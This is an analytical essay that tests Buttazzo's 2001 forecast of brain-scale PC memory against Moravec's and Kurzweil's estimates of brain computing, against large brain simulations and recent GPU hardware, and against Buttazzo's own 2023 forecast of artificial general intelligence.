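Researchers have used supercomputers to simulate very simplified networks with as many neurons as a human brain. In 2012 an IBM team simulated 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses on Sequoia, a machine with about 1.6 petabytes of memory. The simulation ran 1,542 times slower than real time. The synapses fit in memory because each was little more than an on-off switch. IBM was testing the design of a new chip and said the simulation was not a biologically realistic model of the brain.

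Scientists from Japan and Germany ran a more realistic but much smaller network in 2013 on the K computer, Fugaku's predecessor. The network had 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses, about 1% of Buttazzo's total. The computer took 40 minutes to simulate one second of its activity. Each synapse took up 24 bytes, six times what Buttazzo allowed. At that rate, his 10^15 synapses would need 24 petabytes, nearly all the memory in Colossus.

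In December 2024 a team led by Fudan University in Shanghai published a simulation of 86 billion neurons, the usual estimate for a human brain, and 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran on 14,012 graphics processors and had about 560 synapses per neuron, a little over half of Buttazzo's already low figure. The team based the wiring on brain scans, which show how strongly regions are connected but don't show individual synapses. Izhikevich's 2005 simulation is still the largest by synapse count, but it reached 10^15 only by regenerating the connections instead of storing them.

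Simulations with more biological detail have been limited to much smaller brains. In November 2025, a group including the Allen Institute in Seattle announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The simulation represents each neuron's branching shape and divides the neuron into electrical compartments. Fugaku has enough memory for a human brain by Buttazzo's count, but its most detailed simulation of this kind has about 1/9,000 as many neurons as a person.

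## Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates and Buttazzo's later forecast

Buttazzo supported his date by pointing out that other writers had reached similar ones. In 2001 and again in 2008, he named Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec, and Gregory Paul and Earl Cox, without giving their dates or methods. Moravec and Kurzweil mainly estimated processing speed, which Buttazzo had left out, and they forecast intelligence, not self-awareness. Paul and Cox's *Beyond Humanity* (1996) adds little support, because Buttazzo doesn't say which prediction in its 487 pages resembles his.

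### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted to know how fast a computer must be to do the brain's work. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec started with the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs already did a similar job. The retina sends the brain about a million signals, each reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and updates them about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina takes

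10^6 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, and concluded that matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

The scaling is the weakest step because it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina, and that programmers can find equally efficient ways to imitate it. Moravec also underestimated the retina's size. He gave its area as less than a square centimetre, but an adult's retina covers about 11 square centimetres and is roughly a quarter of a millimetre thick. With those figures, the brain is only about 5,000 times as large as the retina, and the estimate falls to about 5 million MIPS. If computers double in speed every year, as Moravec thought they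 were doing in the late 1990s, the lower estimate brings the date forward by only about four years.

Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against chess. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, its special chips examined 200 million positions a second, which Moravec equated with 3 million MIPS, or 1/30 of his estimate. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about 1/30 of his brainpower to chess, but gave no separate evidence for that fraction. Later programs make the comparison look weaker, because better software let them play well at much lower speeds. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament in Buenos Aires at grandmaster level while running on a mobile phone and examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second.

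Moravec also estimated the brain's memory. He assumed 10^14 synapses at one byte each, which makes 100 million megabytes, or 0.1 petabytes. This matched a rule he had noticed in the history of computers, that a well-balanced machine has about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS. Such a machine takes about a second to run through its whole memory. With less memory it can run only small programs, and with more it runs large ones too slowly, so customers keep the two balanced by choosing whether to spend their next dollar on speed or memory.

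Moravec's speed and memory estimates describe different kinds of program, though. His speed estimate allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions a second, which he said was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He had in mind efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Such a program might not need to store every synapse, but his memory estimate includes them all.

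Moravec expected $1,000 computers to reach both figures in the 2020s. Buttazzo never explained why he used a personal computer as the test, but Moravec had an economic reason for his price. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of 100 of his target, and he thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to create one artificial person when there were already millions of real people. But companies now spend billions of dollars on computers for AI, because one model can serve millions of users. Moravec partly foresaw this, expecting large machines to train programs that their makers would then copy into many cheaper robots.

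In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec describes how his own estimates changed. In the 1970s he put the brain at 10^12 operations a second and thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a computer that fast in about ten years. By the mid-1980s his figure was 10^13, and he expected a $10,000 computer to reach it by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised the figure to 10^14 and lowered the price to $1,000, but the date stayed near 2030 because computing had become cheaper faster than he had expected.

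### Kurzweil's estimate from connections

Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, counted connections. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second in each connection:

10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

This is 200 times Moravec's figure. Kurzweil gives different dates for when computers will reach it. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he expects a $1,000 computer to do so by 2019 or 2020. In the 2001 essay, his mathematical model gives 2023, but he also writes that personal computers will get there "by around 2020". *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, halves the brain figure to 10^16 and keeps the date of 2023.

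In chapter 6 of the 1999 book, Kurzweil also estimates the brain's memory separately, which is the closest his work comes to Buttazzo's calculation. He allows about 10 bits for each of 10^14 synapses, for a total of 10^15 bits, or 0.125 petabytes. A billion bits of RAM cost about $200 in 1998, and he assumes that capacity doubles every 18 months, so he expects the brain's worth of RAM to cost $1,000 by 2023, though the arithmetic gives 2024. He says the date could come sooner, since electronic memory is much faster than the brain and a program can use the spare speed to need less memory. Izhikevich's program did this in 2005.

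Like Buttazzo, Kurzweil calls hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition", but for him the missing part is software. In his 2008 *Scientific American* article *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he expects the software for intelligence to be largely ready by 2029. He also expects machines to claim, very convincingly, that they have feelings. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone.

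### How much the estimates agree

| Forecast | Brain figure | Machine | Date | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buttazzo, memory | 5 × 10^15 bytes | Typical PC | 2029 | One necessary condition for self-awareness is met |
| Moravec, speed | 10^14 instructions per second | $1,000 computer | 2020s | Machines match people at everything by about 2050 |
| Moravec, memory | 10^14 bytes | $1,000 computer | 2020s | The same |
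| Kurzweil, speed | 2 × 10^16 calculations per second | $1,000 computer | 2019 to 2023 | Human-level intelligence by 2029 |
| Kurzweil, memory | 1.25 × 10^14 bytes | $1,000 of RAM | 2023 | The same |

Kurzweil also gives 2029, but as his date for human-level intelligence rather than adequate hardware. The memory estimates are easier to compare, and Buttazzo's is 40 to 50 times the other two because he assumes ten times as many synapses and more bytes for each. Buttazzo's trend formula gives 2022 for both Moravec's 10^14 bytes and Kurzweil's figure. Their dates are close to Buttazzo's partly because he expected memory to grow faster, which offset most of his larger requirement.

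Exponential growth also brings forecast dates close together, even when the estimates of the brain behind them differ widely. Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's speed is 200 times Moravec's, but a computer that doubles in speed every year closes that gap in less than eight years. Anyone who chose an estimate within a few factors of ten of theirs and extended the trends of the 1990s would have reached a date between about 2015 and 2035.

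The forecasts weren't independent. Moravec reached his speed figure without counting neurons, but his memory figure and both of Kurzweil's estimates start from the same 100 trillion connections. Buttazzo took from both men the argument that exponential growth would outlast Moore's law. Including more forecasters adds little independent evidence. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Nick Bostrom extrapolated processor speed in the same way and used Moravec's estimate as one of his two figures for the brain. Forecasts that share an assumption about growth will all be wrong if growth slows, so their agreement was no evidence that it would continue.

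### Speed and memory for $1,000

Speed did keep growing quickly, mostly in graphics processors, which were first made to draw images in games and are now the main hardware for AI. The table shows three that Nvidia sold for gaming PCs. The column of 4-bit operations gives Nvidia's peak rates for AI work with numbers stored in only 4 bits. For the 2025 cards, Nvidia assumes that the chip can skip half of the operations.

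| Card | List price | 32-bit operations per second | 4-bit operations per second | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti (2018) | $999 | 1.3 × 10^13 | 4.3 × 10^14 | 11 gigabytes |
| RTX 5080 (2025) | $999 | 5.6 × 10^13 | 1.8 × 10^15 | 16 gigabytes |
| RTX 5090 (2025) | $1,999 | 1.05 × 10^14 | 3.4 × 10^15 | 32 gigabytes |

Moravec's speed forecast was fairly accurate. The RTX 5090 does slightly more than his 10^14 operations a second, and its 2025 list price of $1,999 was worth about $1,000 in 1998. This leaves out the cost of the rest of the computer, and shops have often charged more than the list price. A graphics processor is also less flexible than the general-purpose machines he described, because it is fast only when it can do the same operation on many numbers at once. Ordinary processors are still far short of the target. AMD's Ryzen 9 3950X, which cost $749 in 2019, ran at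 about 750,000 MIPS in one benchmark, less than 1% of the target. But the 5090 is the fairer test, because simulating a neural network is repetitive work that suits a graphics processor.

Kurzweil was too optimistic. In 2019 Nvidia's fastest GeForce card, the 2080 Ti, fell short of his figure of 2 × 10^16 by a factor of about 1,500 in 32-bit operations and 47 in 4-bit ones. The 4-bit comparison is closer to what he meant, since he assumed future computers would specialise in the simple calculations of neural networks, which he thought were at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. Even in 4-bit operations, the 5090 in 2025 reached only a sixth of his original figure and a third of the one he adopted in 2005.

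Both men's memory forecasts were far off. Moravec estimated the brain's memory at 100,000 gigabytes, over 3,000 times what the 5090 has. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 125,000 gigabytes of RAM by 2023, but it bought about 350 gigabytes at the Hong Kong prices AFP reported from before the recent shortage.

Moravec's rule of one megabyte per MIPS has therefore failed for these machines. The 5090 has about 0.0003 megabytes per MIPS, if we count each 32-bit operation as an instruction. Moravec had allowed for exceptions such as video processors, which he noted have many MIPS for each megabyte, but he didn't foresee that a descendant of the video processor would do most of the world's AI computing. The imbalance suits graphics and current AI models because the chip can use each number many times after fetching it from memory. A company running a chatbot, for example, can apply the same stored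 numbers to many users' questions at once. A chip simulating a brain can reuse numbers less, since each synapse has its own strength and belongs to only one brain.

In *Power and Presence* (1998), Moravec put the personal computers of 1997 at just over 100 MIPS. The 5090 is about a million times faster, so speed doubled roughly every 17 months, while the memory of a typical PC doubled less than once every three and a half years. Buttazzo left out speed and chose to extrapolate memory, which grew more slowly.

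### Buttazzo's 2023 forecast

Buttazzo returned to the subject in *Rise of artificial general intelligence* (2023), a few months after ChatGPT's release. He recalls that his 2001 article gave 2029 as a possible date for meeting "the conditions necessary for the development of conscious machines", and asks whether the estimate is still realistic. The plural "conditions" overstates the earlier claim, which dated only one condition. He doesn't check the estimate or mention RAM, the 5 petabytes or his trend formula, although the memory of an ordinary PC would have shown how far growth had fallen behind the formula.

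In his later forecast, Buttazzo predicts artificial general intelligence, a machine that matches human intellectual ability in all fields, and he calls the moment it arrives the singularity. He combines results from Moravec and Kurzweil into a single curve that rises past the intelligence of various animals, and extends it to reach the human level around 2030. But Moravec and Kurzweil had plotted computing power, and marked animals on their charts to show how much computing power they thought each brain had. Moravec did expect AI to improve in step with hardware, but Kurzweil warned that matching the brain's hardware would not by itself produce human-level intelligence. Buttazzo labels the vertical axis as intelligence, so his curve doesn't account for the software a machine would also need.

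He also lists his own 2001 article among works that predicted the singularity for around 2030, alongside works by Moravec, Kurzweil, Bostrom and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, though the 2001 article contained no such prediction. In 2001 he reported that Moore's law might end around 2020, but in 2023 he wrote that it "is still valid today", with a doubling time of 18 months.

Buttazzo allows that the singularity might not come until 2040 to 2050. He points out that current models can behave unpredictably in situations their training hardly covered, and that attackers can fool them by slightly altering an input. He also expects governments to regulate AI as they regulate genetic engineering. These reasons are sensible, but they mostly concern when people will trust AI to drive cars or fly planes, and a machine could match human intelligence before anyone allowed it to do either.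 The dates come from a survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, who in 2012 and 2013 asked AI researchers when there would be an even chance of human-level machine intelligence. The researchers answered years before systems like ChatGPT existed, and Buttazzo doesn't explain how his obstacles would add 10 or 20 years. In his conclusion he returns to 2030 without mentioning the delay.

Buttazzo has hardly changed his mind about consciousness. He writes that human-level intelligence need not bring self-awareness, though nobody can rule out that a complex system with advanced language, perception and reasoning would develop it. He still knows of no way to verify self-awareness, except the practical course of accepting a machine as self-aware if it passes tests that convince us. He now focuses mostly on what superintelligent machines might do. He sees only two extreme outcomes: machines compete with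 people for energy and drive them extinct, or people merge with machines and become immortal.

### Buttazzo's forecast and the AI of 2026

As of December 2026, 2030 looks like a much more reasonable date for artificial general intelligence than 2029 does for a petabyte PC. To meet the older forecast, a typical PC's memory would have to grow about 300,000-fold in three years.

AI, by contrast, has improved quickly. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score, and programmers now give AI agents whole tasks they used to do themselves. Buttazzo's forecast requires human ability in all fields, which AI has not yet reached, but 2030 is still three years away.

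The obstacles Buttazzo described are real too. The driverless-taxi company Waymo reports that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, yet in 2024 it had to update the software of its whole fleet after one car hit a telephone pole. A system can be safer than people on average and still fail in unusual situations, as Buttazzo expected. But such failures have not held back progress in mathematics or programming.

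These abilities have not required a brain's worth of memory. A parameter, a number that training adjusts, is the nearest thing in an AI model to a synapse in Buttazzo's estimate. Kimi K2, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has a trillion parameters, a thousandth of the 10^15 synapses he assumed. The leading American companies don't publish the sizes of their best models, but a model with 10^15 parameters would be hard to train. DeepMind researchers proposed a rule of thumb in 2022 that a model needs about 20 words or word fragments of training text per parameter. By that rule, 10^15 parameters would require dozens of times as much text as there is on the public web.

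None of this refutes Buttazzo's 2001 argument, which set a memory requirement only for self-awareness, but it does make that requirement useful for judging a case he discussed in 2023. In June 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient. The largest version of LaMDA had 137 billion parameters, about 1/7,000 of the connections that Buttazzo had once said a self-aware network must have. By that requirement Lemoine was wrong, but Buttazzo did not apply it to LaMDA.
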